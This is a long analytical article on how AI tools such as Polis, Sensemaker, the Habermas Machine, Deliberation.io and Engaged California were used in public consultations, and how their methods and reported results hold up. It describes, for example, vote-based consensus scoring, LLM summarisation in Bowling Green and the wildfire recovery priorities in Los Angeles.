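Participants in the experiment also judged a petition that came out of the discussion. Jiaxin Pei, one of the developers, described the result as overwhelmingly positive in The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). No government received the petition as part of a consultation.

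### What Washington's consultation produced

The developers began running discussions in Washington, D.C., in March 2025, first about AI in education. On 1 July, the city announced a pilot of Deliberation.io to collect residents' views on its own use of AI. According to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025), the city and the universities would analyse the data and share a report when the pilot ended.

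More than 100 residents took part in a public listening session on 15 July, which combined facilitated small groups with discussion on the platform. The DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's recap, *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), lists their main ideas. Homeowners wanted a single profile of their property with taxes and permits, while renters wanted one chatbot for questions about their rights and benefits. The common theme was a "no wrong front door" service, in which residents wouldn't need to know which agency handles their problem.

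These suggestions are useful, but the recap doesn't separate what people said in the small groups from what they wrote on the platform. It also doesn't report whether opinions changed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether residents would have made the same suggestions at an ordinary town meeting.

The Dynamic Deliberation experiment can't fill this gap, because the city may not have used that method. Pei and colleagues list "dynamic deliberations" among the features still in beta testing. In StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, published about four months after the launch, Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, said that his office and the developers had put together the follow-up questions.

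Participation was open and anonymous, and the platform did not check whether people lived in the city. Miller considered this an advantage because he also wanted to hear from commuters. Lula Chen of the MIT Governance Lab told StateScoop that most users were residents and city employees from all eight wards. City employees have a legitimate interest in how their employer uses AI, but their reasons for supporting or opposing it differ from those of other residents, so reporting their answers separately would make the results easier to interpret.

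Residents who distrust AI might also avoid a consultation about it that runs on an AI platform, which would make the public seem more favourable to the technology than it is. The city's main question was how much the government should be "involved in supporting AI innovation". That wording leaves little room for people who want the city to restrict AI. They might answer "not much", the same answer that people who want the government to leave technology companies alone would give.

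The city responded more explicitly than Nagoya did. In November 2025, it committed to publishing a summary and using residents' ideas to guide its spending on AI and web portals. It also presented the feedback as validating a $4.5 million investment in those portals for the 2026 fiscal year. The feedback may have strengthened the case for that spending, but the city didn't name any decision it had changed in response. When StateScoop reported on the pilot, the city had not set an end date for it, so the promised final report had no deadline.

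### An AI facilitator that didn't increase agreement

Another team at Google DeepMind tested AI facilitators that join a live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (May 2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues asked groups of three to divide money among three charities. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with the group in a five-minute text chat, then proposed a final split. The researchers donated $7,200 based on the participants' decisions.

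The main experiment had 675 participants in 225 groups of three. Each group completed three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with an LLM that summarised the discussion, and one with an LLM that looked for problems such as agreeing too early or not giving reasons. The researchers measured how similar the members' splits were before and after the chat. Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly more than discussion alone.

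The median group without a facilitator already scored 100 out of 100 after discussion, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had also told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence over the donations, which gave them a reason to compromise quickly. The result is good evidence that an AI facilitator adds little agreement when people are already willing to agree, but weak evidence about groups with serious disagreements.

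Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. In the transcripts, however, people's shares of the messages were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and groups wrote an average of 14 messages with a facilitator and 15 without. Participants may have felt more included because the AI acknowledged what they said. That has some value, but a city shouldn't treat the feeling as evidence that quieter people spoke more.

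The facilitators also affected where the money went. Compared with having no facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI could make a participant's unusual proposal seem more reasonable by repeating it, and turn it into a starting point for the group.

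This analysis was exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, the researchers could have found a difference in any of 18 comparisons, although a result this strong (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The test may still overstate the certainty if it treated the choices of three people who had just agreed on a split as independent. Even so, the finding is a reason to check what a group decides as well as how much it agrees, because the agreement scores alone gave no sign that the facilitators made a difference.

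The three experiments tested different kinds of help:

| | Habermas Machine | Dynamic Deliberation | Charity experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Agree on a statement about a disputed policy | Comment and vote on a political question | Divide money among charities |
| Contact between participants | None | Reading and voting on comments | Live chat |
| AI's role | Drafts and revises a statement | Drafts a statement and proposes the next question | Posts in the chat |
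| Comparison for the result below | Reading and rating others' opinions | Continuing with the original question | Chat without AI |
| Main measure | How many people take the same side | Nuance of the discussion and preference for its outcome | Similarity of three budget splits |
| Result | Agreement rose by about 8 points | More nuance and stronger preference | No significant gain in agreement |

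The charity experiment therefore doesn't contradict the other two. Under a quarter of the Habermas Machine's groups started out unanimous, so they had more room to move towards agreement. It is also easier to gloss over a disagreement in a written statement than in a budget. Two people can endorse the same sentence about "fair" bus services while meaning different things by "fair", but they can't split a budget between charities without agreeing on each one's share.

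The charity experiment used small, fast models from 2025. Stronger models might facilitate better, but they wouldn't remove the ceiling on agreement, and they might be more persuasive when they steered a group.

### Whether the machine smooths over real conflict

A system trained to win endorsement could learn to write statements that nobody objects to because they decide nothing. All five residents might endorse "We want public transport that works for everyone", but the council would still not know what to do with the bus stop. The council might also conclude that the dispute was over and treat residents who kept objecting as unreasonable.

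Some political theorists consider agreement the wrong goal. Chantal Mouffe, whom Tessler and colleagues cite, has argued since the 1990s that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every supposed consensus excludes someone. *The Peacemaking Machine*, the GovLab's account of a talk by the Habermas Machine's developers, raises the narrower concern that AI should not force people to compromise on deeply held beliefs. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the system, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, and its developers accept that participants may miss the chance to get to know each other.

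The developers reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree with part of it. Tessler and colleagues call this "settled disagreement". They see common ground as a shared starting point for later decisions.

Some of their results support this reply. The panel rated the machine's statements as more informative than the human mediators', which would be surprising if they were bland. The revised statements gave minorities extra weight. The assembly's views on Brexit did not change, so the machine evidently doesn't produce agreement on every subject.

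But the reply describes what a statement can do, while the system mainly selects statements that people are likely to endorse. The voting rule will choose a statement that avoids the disagreement if it is more popular than one that spells it out. The researchers also treated a rise in group agreement as a success. By that measure, a group that understood its disagreement much better but remained split three to two would show no improvement.

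Between April and July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a related method, which combined online dialogues, LLMs and a ranking system that favours statements with support across groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that they produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each with at least 84% support. This much agreement is notable during a war, but the participants all worked for peace already, so the figures don't show how many other Israelis and Palestinians would accept the statements.

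An organiser can reduce the risk of false consensus by asking for a statement in two parts, one covering the group's agreements and the other its remaining disagreements. Participants could vote on each part, and the organiser could publish the support from each side separately. For the bus stop, the first part might be that care-home residents need a stop within fifty metres, and the second that the group is still split on whether the city should cut another service to pay for it.

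## Polis in Taiwan and Bowling Green: mapping opinions and summarising them

Polis, an open-source website that dates from 2012, uses participants' votes to find statements that people with different views support. The participants write the statements themselves, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a statement for a group to accept. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, describes the basic procedure on its page *Polis*. Each statement can be up to 140 characters long, and the website shows the statements to other participants in partly random order. They vote agree, disagree or pass on each one.

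Polis participants can't reply to each other's statements. This prevents quarrels and makes it as easy for the thousandth person to join as the tenth. But if a statement is factually wrong, participants can only vote against it or write a new statement, which many earlier voters may never see. Participants also don't have to give reasons, so Polis is closer to a survey that the public helps write than to a deliberation.

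The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, acknowledges in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that observers have asked whether Polis is a tool for surveying a population or for developing consensus. Participants may see partial results while they are still voting, which could influence their answers and is therefore a problem for a survey.

### From votes to a map

Polis stores the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Suppose four residents vote on three statements about buses, and the software stores "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as −1:

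| Resident | Keep the stop outside the care home | Close little-used stops to save money | Run buses later in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | Not seen |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | Not seen | 1 |

In a large consultation, most of the table is empty because no one person votes on thousands of statements, so the software fills the gaps with estimates. One simple method is to use the average of other people's votes on the same statement. B would get 1 for evening buses, and D would get −0.33 for closing little-used stops. The second estimate is doubtful, since D opposes keeping the care-home stop and may well want to close others too. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the objection that filling gaps attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

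Polis then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which participants differ most. Here, the main difference is between people who want to keep stops and people who want to close them. Evening buses don't affect the result because everyone has the same value in that column. With hundreds of statements, the software keeps only the two strongest directions to draw each participant as a point on a flat map. Grossi notes that PCA was not designed for the yes-or-no data that Polis collects.

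Finally, a method called k-means divides the points into groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. With two centres, A and B form one group, and C and D the other. Some people may be far from the centre of their group, so the group's typical opinions may not describe them well.

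The map therefore shows what people disagree about. If the four residents agreed on fifty other statements about buses, the map would look the same. Polis needs a separate calculation to find points of agreement.

### A score for agreement across groups

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a score for each statement. For every group, the software divides the number of agree votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results:

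$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{\text{agrees}_g + 1}{\text{votes}_g + 2}$$

Adding one to the agree votes and two to the total votes prevents the software from dividing by zero when nobody in a group has voted, and gives that group a neutral value of 1/2. It also stops a single vote from counting as unanimous support, since one agree vote out of one gives 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose the software has divided 100 residents into groups of 80 and 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

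| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| Second | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores more than twice as high because it has 70% support in both groups. The developers designed the score to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it.

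This gives small groups a lot of influence, since each of the 20 people has four times as much effect on the score as each of the 80. That may be justified when the smaller group is a minority whose interests the majority tends to ignore. But when anyone can take part, a well-organised lobby could form its own group and lower the score of any statement it disliked.

The score also depends on how many groups the software creates and where it draws the boundaries between them. If it had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with supporters of each statement spread evenly between them, the first statement would score 0.56 and the second 0.48, reversing the ranking without anyone changing a vote. A statement with 75% support in every group scores about 0.56 with two groups and 0.42 with three, so organisers can't compare scores from consultations with different numbers of groups.

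### How far the software determines the groups

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the votes from 119 Polis consultations. The median consultation had 332 participants and 128 statements. He found that the opinion groups Polis identifies depend partly on the developers' choices.

Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, even if a single group would describe them better, so the existence of groups is not evidence of a divided public. Of the 114 consultations with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two.

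The software updates the map from the previous result as votes arrive, so the final groups depend on the order of the votes as well as the votes themselves. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone in 112 consultations. He got the same number in 70, a higher one in 33 and a lower one in nine. A headline such as "the city has two camps" is therefore clearly less reliable than the votes behind it, though the recalculated numbers aren't necessarily better.

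Outsiders can't fully check the groups Polis reports. Organisers can publish the votes, but the exported data doesn't include the intermediate steps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups. He recommends that organisers do their own analysis after voting closes. For example, they could publish which statements keep a high score under several different groupings.

The developers also decided which statements participants were most likely to see. From January 2018, a formula favoured new statements, statements that separated the groups, and statements with a high rate of agreement. Suppose ten people have voted on each of two statements that are otherwise alike. If all ten agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, the statements' smoothed agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12. The formula squares this 11-to-1 ratio, so the first statement gets 121 times the weight of the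 second. An unpopular idea therefore had little chance of finding supporters among later participants. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug gave all statements equal weight.

People who read a Polis summary may not feel well represented by it. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff describes, a nationally representative sample saw summaries from Polis and two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences, than by the Polis summary.

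### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

Polis became better known after activists from Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it in 2014 and 2015. Uber had arrived in Taiwan in 2013, and the government had to decide whether to allow it, how to regulate it and how to keep competition with taxis fair. In 2015, three ministries asked vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on divisive issues, to take up these questions. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), the first votes on Polis showed two opposing camps, but several points of agreement between them emerged as participation continued.

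The results informed Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing, which made the consultation the best-known example of a government acting on a Polis map. But Polis was only one of several tools in the process, so the policy can't be attributed to it alone.

The growing agreement is also hard to interpret. People in the two camps may have changed their minds about Uber, or they may have learned to write statements that both camps could accept. Participants kept adding statements, so agreement could have grown without anyone changing their mind. A ministry looking for workable rules might not care which explanation is right, but only a change of mind would be evidence of persuasion. The formula that favours statements people tend to agree with can't explain the result, because Polis didn't introduce it until 2018.

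Other researchers can still examine the votes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the published data from the ride-hailing consultation, which include each group's agree, disagree and pass votes on every statement. Its analysis of agreement between groups includes only statements on which at least 20% of each group voted. This is sensible, because a high score means little if hardly anyone in one group has seen the statement.

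*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* reports dozens of later vTaiwan issues and more than 200,000 participants, but these figures don't measure influence. vTaiwan had no formal power over the government. Officials didn't have to bring it disputes or adopt what participants agreed on. Its influence therefore depended on ministries' willingness to take part. Three ministries had requested the Uber case, so it can't show what happens when officials don't want public advice.

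### Bowling Green's two consultations

Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in 2018 and again in 2025. The first consultation drew about 2,000 people from a population of 65,000, or 3%, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. The local newspaper helped publicise it. Participants found local issues they agreed on, and no LLM was used to summarise what they wrote.

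By 2025, the county had about 150,000 inhabitants and expected 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the county's judge executive (its elected head), had started a planning initiative called BG 2050 with about 100 local leaders. Woodruff and Carlson, in *How a Kentucky community is using AI* (2025), report that Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, then approached him with an AI tool called Sensemaker. Gorman and Jigsaw worked with a local firm, InnoEngine, to launch a Polis consultation called What Could BG Be?, which asked people what they wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years.

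The Bowling Green consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025. According to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* (2026), 7,890 people submitted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes. That averages about 250 votes per idea and 127 per person, compared with a median of 32.5 per person across the consultations that Gelauff studied. Someone who voted 127 times would have seen only about 3% of the ideas.

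Almost four times as many people took part as in 2018. Fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's in-person meetings. The AI is unlikely to have caused the increase since 2018, because Sensemaker analysed the ideas after people had submitted them. The organisers' outreach is a more plausible explanation. Volunteers visited soup kitchens, flea markets, international grocery stores, religious congregations and a college basketball game, and the county brought library iPads to areas with less access to technology.

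Government Technology's *Bowling Green, Ky., Used AI to Drive Public Engagement* (2025) repeats Jigsaw's claim that the AI pilot increased community input nearly 80-fold. The figure matches the ratio of 7,890 participants to the 100 leaders already involved in BG 2050. If it was calculated that way, it compares a public website with an invited committee and does not measure the effect of AI.

### Whether a tenth of residents took part

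Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that more than 7,700 residents participated, "equivalent to one in 10 Bowling Green residents". That ratio is correct for the city's population of just over 76,000. But the consultation covered the whole county, where 7,890 people would be about 5% of the population. Woodruff and Carlson turned the comparison into a claim that about 10% of Bowling Green's residents had participated, which the figures don't support.

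Even the 5% figure assumes that every participant lived in the county. *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, Jigsaw's guide based on the project, explains that the organisers wanted to hear from everyone who lived, worked or spent time there. A commuter from Nashville could therefore have taken part but should not be counted in a percentage of residents. Polis also normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who voted on a phone and again on a laptop could count twice. On the other hand, the population includes young children, so the share of adults who took part could be higher than 5%.

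The larger uncertainty is who took part. The volunteers' long list of places to visit is good evidence of their effort, but it doesn't show how many people at a soup kitchen or a mosque later voted. Participation was anonymous and open to anyone, so even 7,890 participants may not have been representative of the county.

Language may also have been a barrier. Pupils in the county's schools speak more than 100 languages, and the organisers distributed publicity in several. But Jigsaw had built and tested Sensemaker for English. Although the underlying model, Gemini, could process other languages, Jigsaw's tests don't show how well Sensemaker would have summarised an idea written in Burmese or Bosnian.

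Participants told Woodruff and Carlson that the website had been easier to use than a meeting and had made them feel included. One homeowner mentioned using it before work or during a break, which is an advantage over an evening meeting. The BG 2050 plan of 2026 lists the other three interviewees as members of the volunteer groups that helped to write it, so their opinions don't show how the consultation looked to residents with no role in the project.

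Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the consultation the largest town hall in United States history. Whether that is accurate depends mostly on what counts as a town hall, because Polis participants can't reply to each other, whereas people at an ordinary town hall can ask an official a question and hear the answer.

### Screening the ideas

The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* describes two ways an organiser can screen statements on Polis. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a statement only after a moderator has approved it. Under permissive moderation, they see it immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. In either case, a person normally decides, and the website doesn't notify the writer of the decision.

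The developers recommend rejecting spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. If someone writes that the city should build more houses and widen the roads, an agree vote could refer to either proposal. The moderator can split the statement in two and submit each half.

Removing duplicates is riskier. The developers give the example of rejecting "Traffic management has been really bad" because participants can already vote on "We need better traffic management". But someone might think traffic management has been poor and still not want the city to spend more on it, and votes on the second statement alone would not capture that opinion.

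Jigsaw doesn't explain in its guide which of the two methods the Bowling Green organisers used, how many statements they rejected, or why. Its only advice on keeping out bad actors is to work with the platform's provider. The phrase "unique ideas" suggests that somebody removed duplicates, but Jigsaw doesn't say how strictly.

In other consultations with an open-ended list of statements, Gelauff found that organisers rejected a median of 30% of what participants submitted. Participants had passed on rejected statements with at least ten votes more often than on comparable statements, but had not disagreed with them significantly more. This suggests that moderators mostly remove confusing or irrelevant statements, not controversial ones, but the analysis can't cover statements rejected before anyone could vote.

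### How Sensemaker writes its report

Sensemaker uses an LLM to organise and describe the ideas, but relies on votes to determine which ones have broad support. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes three main steps.

First, the LLM reads the statements and proposes topics and subtopics. In Bowling Green, local leaders had started with eight areas, such as housing and tourism. Sensemaker found 12 topics and 70 subtopics, including school education, which was not among the original eight.

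The LLM then sorts the statements into these topics in batches. It can put a statement in more than one topic, so an idea about wheelchair access at bus stops could appear under both transport and inclusion. When Jigsaw repeated the process, the LLM put about 90% of statements in the same topics. At that rate, around 390 of Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas could change topic in a second run. The software could also make the same mistake every time, so consistent results aren't necessarily correct.

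In the last step, the LLM summarises each subtopic. It describes up to five themes based on the text of the statements, without using the votes. A separate part of the summary covers common ground and differences of opinion. The software selects statements for that part using only the votes, and excludes any statement with fewer than 20 votes. Citations in this part link to the original statements and their vote counts, so readers can check the LLM's wording.

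An overview at the top summarises the themes, but in the documented version it doesn't draw on the common ground or the differences of opinion. An official who reads only the overview would therefore learn what people wrote about but not what they supported. For example, if 40 people each suggested a different theme park and most voters rejected them all, theme parks could still appear as a prominent theme.

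The same problem affects counts of ideas. Gorman told Google that Sensemaker had identified 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than for any other topic, and called such data a "gamechanger" for setting priorities. But a topic may attract many ideas only because it is easy to think of them. For example, one person could submit ten ideas for concert halls, which would outnumber a single statement about fixing the city's drains that hundreds of people support.

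Sensemaker rates agreement on each subtopic from "low" to "high" by comparing its share of common-ground statements with the shares in other subtopics. If 60% of statements about parks were common ground and the figure for most other subtopics was 80%, parks could get a "low" label even though people agreed on most of the statements.

The documentation's example runs Sensemaker with the "aggregate vote" setting. If this setting adds up everyone's votes, it loses the distinction that Polis's consensus score is designed to capture. In the earlier example with groups of 80 and 20, the first statement would rank higher because 76% of all voters support it, even though 16 of the 20 in the smaller group oppose it.

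In April 2025, Jigsaw put the cost of analysing about 1,000 statements with the software at under one dollar. At that rate, analysing Bowling Green's ideas would have cost roughly four dollars. The company checked the summaries for invented content by hand and with another model, but the documentation doesn't include the results.

### Why so many ideas had 80% support

The organisers were struck by how much people agreed. According to Gorman, well over half of the ideas had an agreement rate above 80%. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* (2025) lists some that had nearly unanimous support: attracting more medical specialists so that residents don't have to travel to Nashville, preserving historic buildings, and using existing retail space before building more.

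Agreement is common on Polis, though. Across the consultations Gelauff studied, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. This is a much lower bar than 80% support, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the format encourages agreement. People tend to propose things they think others will like, and the 140-character limit leaves little room to mention drawbacks.

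The question in Bowling Green probably added to this effect. The organisers asked people what they wanted over 25 years, without setting a budget or making them choose between ideas. Almost anyone can support a statement calling for more medical specialists when it doesn't specify who would pay for them.

A later analysis of the votes, *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), gives some support to this explanation. It translates the results into categories for county planners, and found overwhelming support for more sidewalks and safer crossings, and broad support for bike lanes and trails. Support was more mixed for transport projects that required major tax increases or took space from cars. Residents broadly agreed on the need for affordable housing but were more divided on rent regulation, mandates and taxes to provide it.

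The high agreement rates therefore help identify shared aims, but they are weak evidence that county residents would accept the policies needed to achieve them. A second round could have tested this by attaching a cost to each of the most popular ideas or asking people to divide a fixed budget among them.

### Google's figures on time and approval

Google, which made Sensemaker, reports that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work on the project and that 83% of local residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan.

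The 28 days are local leaders' estimate of how long they would otherwise have spent going through the public's input by hand, according to Jigsaw's guide. Nobody analysed the same ideas without Sensemaker for comparison. The estimate is plausible, since reading 3,940 ideas and sorting them into 70 subtopics takes time, but people who have just received a finished report may find it hard to judge how long they would have taken to write one.

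The LLM produced its report within minutes, but this was only part of the work. Volunteer groups then spent months reviewing the results and combining them with their own ideas. More than a year after the consultation, *Community Sentiment Analysis* sorted the results again because Sensemaker's topics didn't match the sections of the county's planning documents.

The 83% figure measures people's expectations and doesn't show whether the plan is better. Jigsaw surveyed participants and local leaders after the consultation, so the "local residents" may all have been people who had chosen to take part. Google Cloud doesn't report how many people answered or how they were selected. Another result, that 90% of the leaders surveyed felt they understood the community's wishes better, has the same weaknesses.

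### What reached the 2026 plan

On 30 April 2026, the organisers presented their strategic plan to the Warren County Fiscal Court, the county's governing body. The plan, BG 2050 Initiative's *this is how we build the BG we believe in* (2026), contains nine priority initiatives. Eight volunteer groups, with members from local businesses, public bodies and charities, developed the recommendations after reviewing the public's ideas.

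Several of the public's proposals appear in the plan, but not all of the popular ones do:

| Proposal | Public response in 2025 | Plan of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More medical specialists | Nearly unanimous support | Recruit in shortage areas such as endocrinology, obstetrics and mental health |
| Preserve historic buildings | Nearly unanimous support | Define historic areas, protect them through zoning and fund restoration |
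| Reuse existing retail space | Nearly unanimous support | List vacant buildings for investors and fund their reuse |
| Develop the riverfront | Strong support | Restaurants, music and recreation by the river |
| More entertainment venues | 330 ideas for venues and activities | More venues of all sizes, possibly including an amphitheatre |
| More sidewalks | Overwhelming support | Connected greenways and more non-car transport, but no mention of sidewalks |
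| Passenger rail to Nashville | Especially strong enthusiasm | Not included |

The first five proposals match the plan, but as in Nagoya, the ideas may have come from elsewhere. The plan doesn't show how much public support each proposal had or which ones came from residents. It also includes a larger convention centre and a place on the Kentucky Bourbon Trail, without showing whether the public asked for either.

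Gorman told Google that the data had helped the county to open talks with the federal government about funding for the riverfront. But he also told County News that the county had already held numerous planning sessions about it, and that the consultation helped to affirm and refine existing ideas. The consultation therefore didn't start the project, though public support may have sped it up.

The amphitheatre is the clearest sign of influence. County News reports that the feedback led the county to begin exploring one by the river, though it has not yet committed to building it.

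There may be good reasons to leave out passenger rail, since a county can't build a railway to Nashville by itself, but residents who voted for it would have to guess at them. Sensemaker's report was already sorted by topic, so publishing a decision and a reason for each of the most popular ideas would have taken little extra work.

The plan is also only a set of recommendations. The county's next comprehensive plan, due in the 2027 planning cycle, will have more direct effects because it will guide zoning and public investment. *Community Sentiment Analysis* is meant to bring the public's votes into that process. Its "Consensus Index" separates ideas with support across all groups of voters from ideas that divide them, a distinction lost in a simple total. However, the main document gives no formula that residents could use to check the results.

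The analysis also includes judgements that can't be derived from vote counts, describing some unpopular proposals as "novelty-style", "ideologically charged" or "culture-war-coded". Such labels may be fair for flying cars, but they could lead planners to dismiss a serious minority view. Planners would do better to read the statements themselves and see how each group voted.

### Invitations for "We the People"

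In 2025, Jigsaw and pollster Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan Institute began a national project called We the People. It invited people from all 435 congressional districts, whereas in Bowling Green anyone could join through a public website, which volunteers publicised locally. By November, more than 2,500 people had contributed to We the People, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

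Spreading invitations across the country prevents a few large cities from supplying all the participants. But 2,500 people is an average of fewer than six per district, far too few to show a member of Congress what their voters think. The group may not represent the country either, because people chose whether to take part.

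## Engaged California: a consultation with wildfire survivors

A government can also consult only the people affected by an event. California used Engaged California, a new online program for discussions between residents and the state, to ask survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles County wildfires what the recovery should prioritize. The fires killed nearly 30 people and destroyed over 16,000 structures, McKenzie Jackson reported for California Black Media. Altadena and Pacific Palisades suffered the worst damage.

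The state's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) runs the program. *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool*, a Zócalo Public Square column by an unpaid adviser, reports that ODI had planned to begin with social media rules for young people, but that the state switched to the fires a few weeks before the launch. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, also advised the program, which was modeled on Tang's work in Taiwan.

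### From comments to an action plan

Anyone who had lived or worked in the evacuation zones, or had been affected by the evacuations, could join. According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, participants had to be at least 18 and follow a civility pledge, and they were not paid. They posted anonymously, and ODI had the discussion moderated.

In the first stage, from mid-March to 16 May 2025, participants rated the importance of ten topics, such as housing and wildfire prevention. They also wrote comments, replied to each other and voted for comments they liked. ODI staff then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, to find themes and disagreements. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* describes how they tried different prompts and concentrated on answers that kept recurring. As with Sensemaker, consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, but ODI published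 all the comments, so anyone can repeat the analysis with another model.

The next step gave the organisers much more influence. A group of policy, disaster-relief and community leaders used generative AI and their own expertise to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. ODI's report on the results, *LA aligns on recovery plans*, doesn't show which comments led to each option or which proposals the group left out.

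One option was "Increased housing density and expedited permits". Residents had disagreed about density, and some opposed any increase in an area with a high fire risk. Someone who wanted faster permits but no extra housing had no good way to vote on it. The report's chart runs from the least popular option to the most popular, and this one comes first. (The 92% support printed beside it looks like a display error.)

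In the summer, new and returning participants discussed and voted on the 19 options using a platform called Ethelo. The software put the five options with the most support into an action plan. ODI had wanted this stage to deal with difficult trade-offs, such as whether to rebuild quickly or more safely, but these five options mostly avoid them. For example, the most popular option, burying power lines, doesn't specify who would pay, a question residents had already argued about.

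### How many people took part, and who they were

By July 2025, nearly 8,000 people had signed up. ODI invited more than 3,000 to take part, and over 900 did. The second stage produced 1,504 comments and replies and 3,977 votes, or about 209 votes per option. ODI's report doesn't include the number of voters, but it would be about 209 if everyone rated every option and higher if some people skipped options.

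Later publicity made the consultation sound larger. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), based on an announcement by the governor's office, credits "thousands of local voices" with producing 19 recommendations. These were options for residents to vote on, and only five reached the plan.

ODI's report has no figures on participants' age, race or income, or on how many rented their homes. This is a serious gap because the fires did not affect everyone equally. Nearly half of the Black households in Altadena lost their homes or suffered major damage, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Recovery from 2025 wildfires gaining ground but challenges remain, new report finds*. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether those households had a proportionate say.

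According to the report, residents of both fire zones ranked the same three needs highest. This is evidence that the plan reflected the priorities of more than one neighbourhood, but owners and renters within each zone may have wanted different things.

### What governments did about the five priorities

ODI's report lists actions by the state, the county, the city and utilities under each priority. Some match what residents voted for better than others:

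| Priority | Average support | Main response listed | Match with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines | 92% | Governor's order to speed up the work | Close, but the order came months earlier |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | Full reservoirs, funding applications and a fire-code change | Partial, since the code change lets people rebuild before upgrades are finished |
| Strengthen emergency communication networks | 86% | Reviews of alerts and evacuation warnings | Partial, since residents voted for networks that work when phone lines fail |
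| Catalogue financial support | 82% | Loans, grants and mortgage relief | Partial, since the list contains aid but no catalogue |
| Provide teams to help with permits | 82% | One-stop centres, extra staff and AI plan checks | Close, but the report gives no starting date for the centres |

The report doesn't explain how "average support" was calculated, and it may not be the share of people in favour. For instance, if a neutral vote counted as 50%, an option with 64% of voters strongly in support and the rest neutral would score 82%.

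Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on power lines in March 2025. Residents started commenting only in the middle of that month and didn't vote until the summer, so the vote can't have caused the order and the comments are very unlikely to have. They may have affected how utilities carried out the work, but the report gives no example.

The communications priority shows how a request can change during a consultation. Martin Gordon, who lost his home in the Eaton fire, said he wanted people to know about the lack of warning in Altadena (Suter, 2025, *New online platform gives fire victims opportunity to have more say*). Residents voted on an option about keeping people connected when phone towers fail, which wouldn't help if officials sent the warning too late. ODI's summary then described the priority as timely alerts, and the county ordered an outside review of its alert system. That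 response may well address Gordon's complaint, but it isn't quite what residents voted for.

### Whether the consultation led to Archistar

The company Archistar makes AI software that checks building plans before officials review them. On 16 July 2025, the governor's office listed the software's launch in Los Angeles among actions that "deliver on what survivors said they need" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom invites LA Fire survivors to continue shaping rebuilding efforts*, 2025). *Newsom calls on fire survivors to help shape rebuilding*, in the Santa Monica Daily Press, went further and called the software one of the consultation's first tangible results.

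There is some evidence for a connection. Residents had asked for an easier permit process, ODI had shared its findings with state, county and city officials, and the test version launched two months after the first stage closed.

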